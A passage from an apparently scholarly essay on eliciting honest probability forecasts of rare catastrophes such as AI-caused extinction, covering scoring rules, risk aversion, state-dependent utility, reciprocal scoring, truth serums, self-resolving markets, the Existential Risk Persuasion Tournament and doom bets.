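*r*/(1 − *r*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [marginal utility if the event happens / marginal utility if it doesn't]

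Economists often assume that a person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the money. The flood would halve Elena's wealth, so the last fraction is 2. Her true odds are 1/9, so her reported odds are 2/9, and she reports a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich 2010; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2013) derives the condition for every proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic one, so changing the rule won't help Elena's forecast. A bigger payment won't help either. If she has $200,000 and *k* is $100,000, her best report rises to nearly 20%, because the payment itself is now a risk she wants to even out.

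Elena's report looks like the severity effect, although she isn't exaggerating for the owners' benefit and dread hasn't changed her belief. Suppose a researcher gave paid forecasters like her a matched pair of questions, with the water missing their houses in the mild version. They would report 10% for the mild version and 18% for the severe one, and payment would have created that eight-point gap even though their beliefs were the same for both.

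The effect depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to the forecaster after the event, which can differ from how bad the event is. A bereavement can be terrible without changing the value of a dollar, and the report is then accurate. Good news can also distort a report. Someone with logarithmic utility who sees a 10% chance of an AI boom that would make them ten times richer would report about 1%.

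Kadane and Winkler studied scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes (which pay out if the event happens) in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999). All three methods yield the forecaster's true belief if the forecaster values every dollar equally, but they can yield a different number if the forecaster doesn't and also has another stake in the event.

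The statistician Bruno de Finetti hoped to avoid such trouble by keeping payments small, since a few dollars hardly change how much the next dollar is worth to the forecaster. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that small payments are not enough. The forecaster's fortune, leaving aside the payment for the forecast, must also be independent of the event, so that learning whether the dam had failed would tell you nothing about how rich the forecaster is. Elena fails this condition because of her house, but an engineer in another country with no money in the water company probably meets it.

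Hardly anyone forecasting AI catastrophe is free of a financial stake in the outcome. The event would affect pensions, jobs and share prices all over the world, and AI researchers often own shares in AI companies. It's also unclear which way this stake would distort their forecasts, since money might be very valuable to the survivors of one catastrophe and useless after another.

### Paying in chances of a prize

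Paying forecasters causes a milder problem even when they have no stake in the outcome. Most people are *risk-averse*, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average payment for a steadier one. Under the quadratic score, a report of 50% earns the same whether or not the event happens, so risk-averse forecasters move their reports towards 50%. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove this for a broad class of proper rules in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* and show that the shift grows with risk aversion. In an extreme case, someone with logarithmic utility and no wealth besides the payment would report about 22% for an event they considered 10% likely.

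This raises forecasts of rare events whether they are mild or severe, so it can distort a forecast without widening the severity gap. Researchers often respond by paying less. This works when the payments are very small, but Armantier and Treich show that an intermediate cut can make the distortion worse for some people, depending on how their risk aversion changes with income.

In *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove that no fixed schedule of money payments can reliably elicit a probability from someone whose attitude to risk is unknown. The payer sees whether the event happened, but not the forecaster's belief or attitude to risk.

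The usual solution is to pay forecasters in lottery tickets. Under the *binarized scoring rule*, the score sets the forecaster's chance of winning one fixed prize. With the quadratic version, someone who reports 10% has a 19% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 99% chance if it doesn't. If they believe the probability is 10%, their overall chance of winning is 91%, and any other report lowers it. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, anyone who wants the prize should maximise their chance of getting it, whatever their attitude to risk.

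This assumes that people combine the chance of the event with the chance in the lottery, as 0.1 × 19% + 0.9 × 99%. Schlag and van der Weele cite experiments for and against the claim that lottery tickets make people behave as if indifferent to risk.

The rule may also be too complicated to work as intended. Consider a forecaster who believes 5%. Reporting 5% gives a 99.75% chance of the prize if the event doesn't happen and 9.75% if it does. Reporting 25% gives 93.75% and 43.75%. The truthful report is better, with an overall chance of 95.25% against 91.25%. But the false report lowers the chance by six points in one case and raises it by thirty-four in the other, so it looks better to anyone who doesn't weigh the cases by their probability. Healy raises this concern and points to work by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson. In 2022 they reported that telling people about the rule's incentives led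 to more false reports, and that these leaned towards the middle of the scale, which for a rare catastrophe means overstating the probability.

A simpler method asks the forecaster to choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, in each of 100 rows. Option A always pays $8 if the event happens. Option B pays $8 with a 1% chance in row 1, a 2% chance in row 2, and so on up to 100%. Someone who believes the event has a 10% chance prefers the bet in the first nine rows and the lottery from row 11 onwards. The researcher picks one row at random and pays out the option chosen there, so a false answer can't help the forecaster and may leave them with the worse option.

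Economists call this *probability matching*, a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. In the shorter form, the forecaster states a probability and a computer draws one at random. If the drawn number is higher, the forecaster gets a lottery with that chance of winning the prize. Otherwise, the forecaster gets the bet. Healy shows that the list needs weaker assumptions than the binarized rule, because people only have to pick the option they prefer in each row.

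### When the prize itself depends on the event

Lottery tickets and lists deal with risk aversion over the payment, but neither deals with Elena's house. Let the prize be worth *v*₁ to her if the dam fails and *v*₀ if it holds. The bet is worth *p* × *v*₁, because she collects only if the dam fails. A lottery with chance *x* is worth *x*[*p* × *v*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *v*₀], because she may collect either way. These are equal when

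*x*/(1 − *x*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*v*₁/*v*₀)

The best report under the binarized rule follows the same formula. A small prize is worth about twice as much to Elena after the flood, so she again reports 18%.

If the prize would be worthless after the event, *v*₁ is zero and so is the best report. For example, even a 1% chance of $8 today is better than a bet that pays only after human extinction. A forecaster who considered extinction 99% likely should therefore choose the lottery in every row, just like one who considered it impossible. Under the binarized rule, both should report zero because that gives them the best chance of a prize if extinction doesn't happen.

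A researcher can't detect this by changing the prize. Healy lists the assumption that the switching point is the same for any prize, which is easy to check by offering $8 to some people and $80 to others. But Elena would report about 18% for either prize, and someone forecasting extinction would report zero for either, so both would pass the check while reporting the wrong number.

If the researcher knew how much the event would change the value of money to the forecaster, she could correct the distortion. Elena's reported odds are 2/9, and halving them gives her true odds of 1/9, a probability of 10%. But *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains that willingness to bet reflects both belief and the relative value of money in the two outcomes, so the researcher needs another source of information about one of them. The distortion is also hard to guess. If the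 flood would cut the value of Elena's wealth to a quarter, she would report odds of 4/9, and halving them would give a probability of 18% instead of 10%. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that methods of this general type cannot give unbiased beliefs when the experimenter can't see the stakes, even after several experiments on the same person.

In a laboratory, the experimenter can sometimes remove the forecaster's stake in the outcome. If a participant plays a game and also predicts how the other player will behave, the experimenter can toss a coin and pay for either the game or the prediction, so that the participant can't use the prediction to insure against a bad result in the game. This method can't remove Elena's stake, because a flood would affect her whether or not she was paid for her forecast.

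A more ambitious proposal uses insurance to cancel the forecasters' stake in the outcome. Before receiving any relevant information, the forecasters play a game in which they insure themselves with lottery tickets. If they update their beliefs by the laws of probability and all play their best strategies, they then act as if tickets were equally valuable whatever happens and as if everyone had started from the same known probability. A scoring rule that pays in tickets then reveals what each forecaster's information implies when combined with that shared probability. If the shared probability were 5% and Elena's information tripled the odds, she would report 13.6%, whatever her own starting probability.

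This method is clever, but it would be hard to use for AI. Forecasters have to play before they learn anything relevant, and AI researchers have been reading about the risks for years. Much of their disagreement may also come from different starting views, which the method deliberately replaces. Trading tickets can't help someone for whom a ticket is worthless after the event. People who struggle with the binarized rule would probably not find the equilibrium of an insurance game either.

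Recent theoretical papers have made progress on related problems, but the two described here don't give a forecaster a reason to care about money after extinction. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, ask when a researcher can pay people to report their beliefs about a decision without changing the decision, and give versions of probability matching that work for some types of problem. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* covers scoring rules for people who dislike risk.

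### Testing stakes with dice

These calculations assume that people notice what is in their interest and act on it. Armantier and Treich tested that in 2009 with 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. An experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice. For each of 30 possible results, with probabilities from 3% to 90%, participants picked one of 149 pairs of payments from a table instead of stating a probability directly. Each pair corresponded to a report under the quadratic score. Participants could earn at most about $9.

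In the basic version, the choices leaned towards 50%, as they should for risk-averse people. Some participants also received a bonus if the event happened, worth about $4 in one group and $18 in another. This reverses Elena's position. The event makes these participants richer, so they should report lower probabilities. They did, and more so with the larger bonus, but by less than the theory predicts. In theory, they should have understated every probability above 25% with the small bonus, and every probability with the large one. The observed threshold for understating was about 48% with no bonus, 43% with the small bonus and 39% with the large one.

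Unfortunately, the bonus made no obvious difference for the least likely events, and most forecasts of catastrophe are in that range. The experiment also didn't include losses, so we can't tell from it whether a real Elena would report 18% or something much closer to 10%.

Other participants received about $4 that they could bet on the event, at a return of two or four times the amount bet. They tended to bet heavily on likely events and report lower probabilities for them, so that the score would compensate them if the bet failed. An AI forecaster with a brokerage account can do the same, and the researcher would not see the trade. Armantier and Treich note that outside the laboratory such stakes are usually much larger than any payment for a forecast.

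Raising the payment tenfold, which made the top prize slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary, moved participants' reports further towards 50%. Two of the ten simplest events had a probability of 5% or less. Across those ten events, participants gave an average of 1.07 reports below 7% or above 93% with ordinary pay, but only 0.02 with tenfold pay. Hardly anyone was willing to risk being badly wrong about a rare event, so high pay led participants to report small probabilities as larger ones.

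Participants who received a flat fee and only imagined the payments gave an average of 2.1 such reports. Their answers were closer to the truth on average but noisier, and they more often ranked a less likely event above a more likely one. Armantier and Treich conclude that not paying for accuracy can be reasonable if one accepts more noise in return for less bias. This seems a good trade-off for a large survey, because averaging over many forecasters reduces noise but not a bias they share.

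### Bonuses for seeing a threat

The experiment in Burkina Faso used dice, which have known probabilities, so it provides little evidence about whether payment can change what people believe. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides more relevant evidence, from five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns on a screen. In the simplest task, a striped patch appeared for 0.15 seconds and participants reported whether it tilted left or right.

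One of the two patterns carried a threat. If a left tilt was the threatening pattern, a left tilt on the screen meant a one in three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds. In the later experiments, participants could lose money instead. Their answers had no effect on the shock or loss, so they could earn the most by reporting the pattern as accurately as possible.

Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns but only 69.8% of threatening ones. This wishful thinking was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. The result may differ from the orchard's partly because participants could do nothing about the shock, and believing it was coming would only have made them anxious for eight seconds. Their stake in the outcome may also matter.

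Engelmann and colleagues then varied the bonus for a right answer. It was €1 or €20 in the first experiment, £0.10 or £8 in the second, and £0.05 or £10, a 200-fold difference, in the third and fourth. In the first three experiments, the larger bonus did not detectably reduce the bias. In the second, for example, the accuracy gap between harmless and threatening patterns was 16.6 points with the small bonus and 17.0 with the large one. Participants took longer to answer for the larger bonus and said that they concentrated harder, but extra effort doesn't help much once the pattern has disappeared.

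This counts against the model of wishful thinking that Engelmann and colleagues began with, in which people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost. In that model, a larger bonus reduces wishful thinking, much as a larger *k* reduces Anna's exaggeration. Anna can make that calculation because she knows what she believes and chooses what to say, but the participants apparently weren't making it about their own beliefs.

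In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which was long enough to count them. The bonus still had no clear effect on the bias in the group as a whole, but it did reduce the bias among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking at either bonus level. This makes sense, because it is hard to deceive yourself about a number you have just counted, but participants chose whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

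The fifth experiment had 600 participants and presented the same sums either as losses or as gains. Participants showed wishful thinking of about 14 points with losses. With gains, the bias was smaller and reversed, with people about five points better at recognising the pattern that brought no gain. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some were insuring themselves by reporting the no-gain pattern, so that they would at least earn the accuracy bonus if no gain came. This reverse bias was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as willing to take risks, as this explanation implies. So even a £1 bonus for accuracy may have distorted answers in the way Kadane and Winkler warned about.

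Other studies of accuracy payments mostly had similar results, according to Engelmann and colleagues' summary. Simmons and Massey found in 2012 that offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy did not correct their excessive optimism about their own team. Lench and Ditto found in 2008 that incentives had no effect on people's optimistic beliefs about misfortunes in their own lives. But Zimmermann found in 2020 that incentives could reduce self-serving errors in memory, where trying harder may well help people recall the facts.

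If this carries over to the severity effect, paying Ben would help only if it led him to better evidence. An AI forecaster can respond to a bonus by reading more papers or rechecking an argument, and that may be worth paying for. But no available count would settle the chance of a catastrophe decades away, and when the evidence is this ambiguous, both dread and hope can easily influence the estimate.

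### Payment and the severity effect itself

No published experiment, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have tested whether paying forecasters for accuracy shrinks the gap between the probabilities they give to severe and mild outcomes when the evidence is the same. Armantier and Treich varied what people stood to gain but not how bad the event was, and Engelmann and colleagues studied a bias in the opposite direction.

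The orchard would suit such a test. Nobody has a stake, and researchers can pay participants immediately because a computer can pick a random tree as soon as they answer. Researchers would randomly assign people to the sour or the poisonous apples, and to a flat fee or a bonus for accuracy. They could use the list of bets and lotteries to avoid pushing answers towards 50%.

They would also have to control how long people see the picture. If it stays on the screen, a bonus may lead people to count trees, and the gap could shrink because they have better evidence. If it appears for only a second, trying harder can't help much, and a smaller gap would suggest that people had been stating more than they believed. Running both versions would show how many participants were like Anna and how many like Ben.

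Suppose severity raises unpaid answers by three points, and answers vary as much as they did in the experiment with the £5 note. The test would then need about 2,000 people in each of its four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that payment removed the whole gap. Detecting that it removed half would take about 8,000 per group. Having each person judge several pictures would reduce these numbers.

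## Scoring forecasts that cannot be settled

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work when the question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. If AI does cause extinction, no forecaster will be alive to be paid. Otherwise, a forecaster who is 40 today has to wait until age 114, and at 3% annual interest, $1,000 paid then is worth about $112 now.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying people for answers that nobody can check. Most of these methods use other people's answers in place of the missing outcome. A bet on whether the world will end can also work if the pessimist receives the money first and pays it back if the world survives.

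### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal scoring* pays skilled forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good track records into two independent teams. Each person submits a forecast, and the closer it is to the other team's median, the bigger the prize. The organiser can pay as soon as both teams have answered.

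Fast payment also prevents Elena from using her forecast as insurance against a flood, because she gets the same amount whether or not the dam later fails.

Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why predicting other people's forecasts could lead to the truth. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy guess gives zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. The forecasters win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. But if everybody knows that one forecaster always does the modelling, the other two have to do it as well to match the answer, and only 500 million remains stable. This works only if they also expect serious modelling to lead everyone to the same answer, which is a strong assumption for forecasts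 about AI.

The paper also has a more general model, in which a forecaster cares about being right, with weight *α*, and about matching the others, with weight *π*. Her best report is

[*α* × (her own estimate) + *π* × (the average she expects from the others)] / (*α* + *π*)

If everyone's information is noisy but unbiased, a forecaster's best guess about the others' average is her own estimate, so she reports what she believes no matter how large the prize is.

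A forecaster may still ignore something that she thinks only she knows, such as an article in a language few others read. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number in advance. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues tested a related method by having people play a simple reporting game many times. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful.

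Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 deaths, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group could win the same prizes by matching the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In a third group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for random prizes. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes but better than random prizes.

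This is a good result, but Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a panel they had reason to think was better than them. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other might behave differently. Lehmann also cites Atanasov and colleagues' 2025 study of low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them on outcomes. Neither experiment varied the severity of an outcome while keeping its likelihood the same.

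### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people to choose an answer from a list and then predict what share of respondents will choose each answer. Respondents earn points if their answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century exceeds 5%. If 40% answer yes but the typical prediction was 25%, each person who answered yes earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 points. Each person who answered no loses 0.22 points, because 60% answered no and the typical prediction was 75%. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

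The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes the chance exceeds 5% has presumably seen something persuasive, and others may have seen it too. She therefore expects yes to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average respondent expects. Someone who believes the chance doesn't exceed 5% expects the same of no. Both expect to earn the most by answering truthfully, as long as everyone else does and all respondents started from the same prior beliefs. Lehmann notes that people's priors often differ a lot in practice, and that respondents can sometimes earn as much or more by colluding.

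Hardly anyone could follow this calculation while filling in a survey, so researchers usually tell respondents only that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it would work equally well without the truth serum. It does seem to make answers more honest. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who were asked hypothetically said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity, while people who really had to pay gave 44%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honesty would earn them the most, said 47%.

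An announcement like that might restrain Anna but not Ben, who would read it with a clear conscience.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can be settled without anyone knowing the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state their own probability. After each forecast, a random draw determines whether the market closes. Forecasters earn money if they moved the probability closer to the final forecast, and lose money if they moved it further away.

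Suppose the latest forecast is 10% and the next person says 20%. If the market closes at 25%, she earns 0.25 × ln(0.20/0.10) + 0.75 × ln(0.80/0.90), or 0.085 points. If it closes at 5%, the weights become 0.05 and 0.95, and she loses 0.077 points.

The final forecast serves as a substitute for the true outcome because the final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and has some information of her own. An early forecaster might try to mislead her, so the last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead of a score. Every scored forecaster is then followed by several people, each with new information, before the final one, and with enough of them lying is no longer profitable. If everyone copies the first forecast, nobody improves on it, so nobody scored against the final forecast earns anything.

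Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk and share the same starting beliefs. They also assume that each person's information is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. The paper has no experiment, and they name testing the market on real people as the most important next step.

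### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the largest use of reciprocal scoring for forecasts of catastrophe. It had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for the quality of their written arguments.

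For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed this pairing in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) to give forecasters feedback in days rather than decades. They called the resulting scores a "silver standard" to be treated warily until shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes.

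According to Hadshar, the scoring rewarded participants for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, so a participant's own long-run forecast did not directly affect their score. Anna could have given an alarming number as her own forecast and a more moderate one as her prediction of everyone else's without losing points.

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The table shows median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction caused by AI by 2100, for everyone in each group and for the fifth of participants who best predicted others' forecasts. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that the human population falls below 5,000.

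| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best predictors among AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI.

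Superforecasters scored better than experts, but there are possible explanations other than their being less affected by severity. Hadshar notes that they scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may know how their friends think.

People may also assume that others agree with them. Since most superforecasters gave low numbers, a participant who also gave a low number would then predict their forecasts well without any special insight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which fits this explanation. It probably isn't the full explanation, because the best predictors' own extinction forecasts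 were well below both groups' medians, and someone who only projected her own view would do best with a view close to those medians. But the top group had only five experts, so the size of the difference means little.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions that have since resolved and their estimates of long-run risk.

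### When everyone's number is too high

Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, but dread has led nearly everyone on both teams to say 4%. The other team's median is then 4%, so a forecaster who follows the evidence and says 2% loses the prize to one who says 4%.

A bigger prize for matching other forecasters moves a forecaster's report further from her own belief. A level-headed forecaster might believe 2% but know that the others will say 4%. If she cares three times as much about matching them as about being right, the formula gives (2 + 3 × 4)/4, or 3.5%. If the prize triples, matching counts nine times as much as being right, and she says 3.8%. A larger payment made Anna's report more honest because it rewarded accuracy.

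Karger and colleagues reply to this worry in the 2021 paper by arguing that if organisers choose people with strong track records, assuming that the others are biased stops being a good way to win. Superforecasters have been well calibrated on elections, economic output and pandemics. But none of the questions behind those records can have been about human extinction, and a forecaster might be excellent at predicting oil prices and still overestimate the probability of something terrible. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such low probabilities, so the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

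Another reply is that an outcome's severity may affect people's predictions of others' answers less than it affects their own answers. The caution account gives some reason to expect this, since underestimating a stranger's answer puts no one's life at risk. A forecaster whose own answer is 4% might therefore guess that others will say 2.5%.

Whether this helps depends on what the organiser scores. In the tournament, participants predicted other people's own forecasts. If those forecasts are inflated to 4%, a guess of 2.5% loses points, and anyone who gets feedback will learn to guess higher. In the two-team version, each team predicts the other team's predictions. If both teams guess calmly, they could settle on 2.5% and win, but they would also win if they both settled on 1% or 6%, so their score doesn't depend on whether the answer fits the evidence.

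No published experiment appears to have tested the reply directly. Harris and colleagues found that severity raised estimates about as much when the harm would fall on a stranger or a distant city, so distance from the harm may not be enough to weaken the effect. However, their participants were estimating how likely an event was, not somebody's opinion of how likely it was.

Strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which seems to count against the reply but doesn't settle the matter. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and guesses that others will say 10%, when they actually say 3%. Her guess is too high, but it is still half her own forecast.

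The orchard example could provide a cleaner test. Some participants would estimate the chance of a bad apple, and others would guess the average answer of people who had read the same story. If the poison story raised the estimates by three points but the guesses by only one, severity would sway people less when they predicted others' answers than when they gave their own. If it raised both by three, the reply would fail.

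Even if dread turns out to affect people less when they predict others' answers, the Bayesian truth serum could reward the wrong answers. In the earlier example, suppose that only 25% would have answered yes on the evidence and that dread raised this to 40%. If dread doesn't affect people's predictions, they expect 25% to answer yes. Yes is then more common than predicted, so people who answered yes out of dread earn points and those who answered no lose them. If people predict the effect of dread correctly and expect 40%, neither answer earns or loses points.

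In a self-resolving market, dread could build up from one forecaster to the next. Suppose each forecaster treats the previous number as sound and adds her own evidence, but dread makes her overstate the odds by a factor of 1.1. After 20 people, the odds are 6.7 times too high (1.1²⁰), so a probability that should be 1% becomes 6.4%. If the same 20 people had answered separately, each from the same sound starting point, dread would have raised their median to only 1.1%. The honesty proof doesn't cover this case because shared fear is not independent information.

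### Paying the pessimist first

A bet doesn't reward forecasters for matching other people's mistakes, because who gains still depends on the outcome. A bet on the end of the world can be worth taking if the optimist pays the pessimist at the start and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Under the terms Caplan published on the blog EconLog, he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human values has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

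If *p* is the probability of doom, the lender expects to get back (1 − *p*) × $200, which equals the original $100 when *p* is 50%. Ignoring interest, someone who thinks doom is less likely than that should lend, and someone who thinks it more likely should borrow. So in theory, the bet shows that Caplan's probability was below 50% and Yudkowsky's was above it.

Interest makes this much less clear. The loan lasts 13 years. If the lender wants 2% a year above inflation for waiting, he needs to expect $129 back, so he breaks even at a 35% chance of doom. At 4% a year, the break-even chance is 17%. At about 5.5% a year, $100 would grow to $200 anyway, so he breaks even only if doom is impossible.

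These figures assume that the lender would otherwise spend the money. If he would have bought a government bond instead, the chance of extinction doesn't affect his decision, because extinction would make the bond worthless too. He only has to compare the 5.5% return with the bond's, given the risk that the borrower won't pay. Similarly, a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 4% above inflation should prefer the bank, since extinction would cancel that debt too.

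The risk of default also lowers the lender's break-even point. If there is a 20% chance that the borrower won't repay even if the world survives, the break-even point falls from 50% to 37.5% without interest, and to 19% with interest at 2%. The lender could ask the borrower to lock away $200 as security, but she would then have less to spend before the end than if she had never bet.

A borrower may also just need the cash. Credit card debt at 15% above inflation grows from $100 to $615 in 13 years, so owing $200 instead saves her money even if she thinks the world is perfectly safe.

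When probabilities are small, these complications obscure the differences between forecasts. Ignoring interest, a fair repayment on a $100 loan is $103.09 for someone who believes the tournament experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI, and $100.38 for someone who believes the superforecasters' 0.38%. Spread over the years to 2100, that difference comes to about 0.04% a year in interest, which no lender could separate from ordinary doubts about whether the borrower will pay.

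Ben would take a bet like Yudkowsky's if dread had convinced him that doom was 60% likely, and he would learn of his mistake only when the repayment fell due. Anna, if she believed 5%, would expect to repay $190 for the $100 she received. The expected loss of $90 gives her a reason not to exaggerate, but if she wants to raise the alarm, she may think the publicity is worth it.

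## Frequencies, odds and comparison scales

Payments and bets give forecasters reasons to choose one answer over another, but forecasters still have to express that answer in some form. They can state the same belief as "very unlikely", 0.3%, 3 in 1,000 or 1 in 333, or place it on a scale marked with familiar rare events, such as death by lightning. Changing the format is an appealing way to address the severity effect because it takes little effort and works even for questions that nobody will ever settle. However, it can also change people's answers about human extinction by a factor of several hundred thousand, and nobody knows how much of that change has to do with severity.

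### Words and percentages

Verbal probability phrases leave the most room for severity to influence judged probability. "Unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities, and anyone who hears it has to pick a point in that range. In *Communicating environmental risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) varied the severity of an environmental event while keeping its frequency the same. People interpreted the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was more severe. The caution account predicts this, since it began with the example of a patient wondering what "a slight chance" of cancer means.

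The person choosing the words has a similar freedom. The weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, for example, picked higher categories for worse impacts. Words can also imply advice. "The dam is unlikely to fail" suggests leaving it alone, and "there is a chance the dam will fail" suggests sending someone to look, although both are true of a 10% risk. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the opposite. So an organiser who wants only the likelihood should ask for a number.

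Percentages are the usual choice. *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009) suggests that a numeric scale makes the task look like a sum with a precise answer, so percentages may also encourage people to work the answer out. But they don't completely prevent severity from affecting probability estimates. People in the orchard experiments answered on a percentage scale, with the trees in front of them, and the poison story still raised their estimates.

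Percentages also work badly for rare events, because many people answer in whole numbers. Suppose Farah thinks an event has a 0.2% chance of happening. If the event is a power cut, she rounds down and writes 0%. If it is the end of humanity, 0% seems reckless to her, so she writes 1%. Her belief is the same in both cases, but she rounds differently because the outcomes differ in severity. A format with more room below 1% would let her write 0.2% both times.

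Some people also use small percentages very loosely. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls a podcast on which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and then, in Karger's paraphrase, put the chance at about 15%. Her stated optimism may have been a better guide to her view than the number.

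### Frequencies

A frequency expresses a probability as a count, such as 3 in 1,000. Counts make it easier to combine the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose Dana thinks a model has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 0.5% chance of killing everybody. She can imagine 10,000 models like it. She would expect 1,000 to escape and five of those to kill everybody, so the overall chance is 5 in 10,000. Psychologists call counts like these, all drawn from the same starting group, *natural frequencies*.

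Thinking about a group of cases could weaken the severity effect by shifting attention from how bad the event would be to how often such events happen. This is promising for dams, because engineers have records of thousands of them. But Dana's 10,000 models are imaginary, so she has to estimate the counts from her own beliefs. If dread has already made the event seem more likely to her, it will raise the counts too.

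Frequencies can also make a harm more vivid. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge whether a patient will hurt someone after leaving a mental hospital. Of the clinicians told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one. Slovic and colleagues attributed the difference to the frightening images of violent people that "20 in 100" brings to mind, whereas "a 20% chance" suggests a single patient who will probably do nothing.

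Those clinicians were reading a probability that somebody else had supplied. When clinicians had to state the likelihood themselves, frequency scales produced lower average answers than percentage scales did, so the common conclusion that frequencies inflate risk is too broad. The two results are compatible because, if 10 in 100 feels more dangerous than 10%, someone trying to convey a certain level of danger needs a smaller number when using frequencies.

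A format can therefore lower a forecast without making the forecaster less afraid. If the organiser publishes the lower number in the same format, it may alarm readers as much as the higher percentage would have.

These experiments don't show how frequencies affect the severity gap, because they were all about violence and included no mild outcome. If frequencies work by evoking vivid images, they might widen the gap among readers, since a poisoned child is worse to picture than a sour apple. The direction is harder to guess for people stating their own estimates.

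### Numerators and denominators

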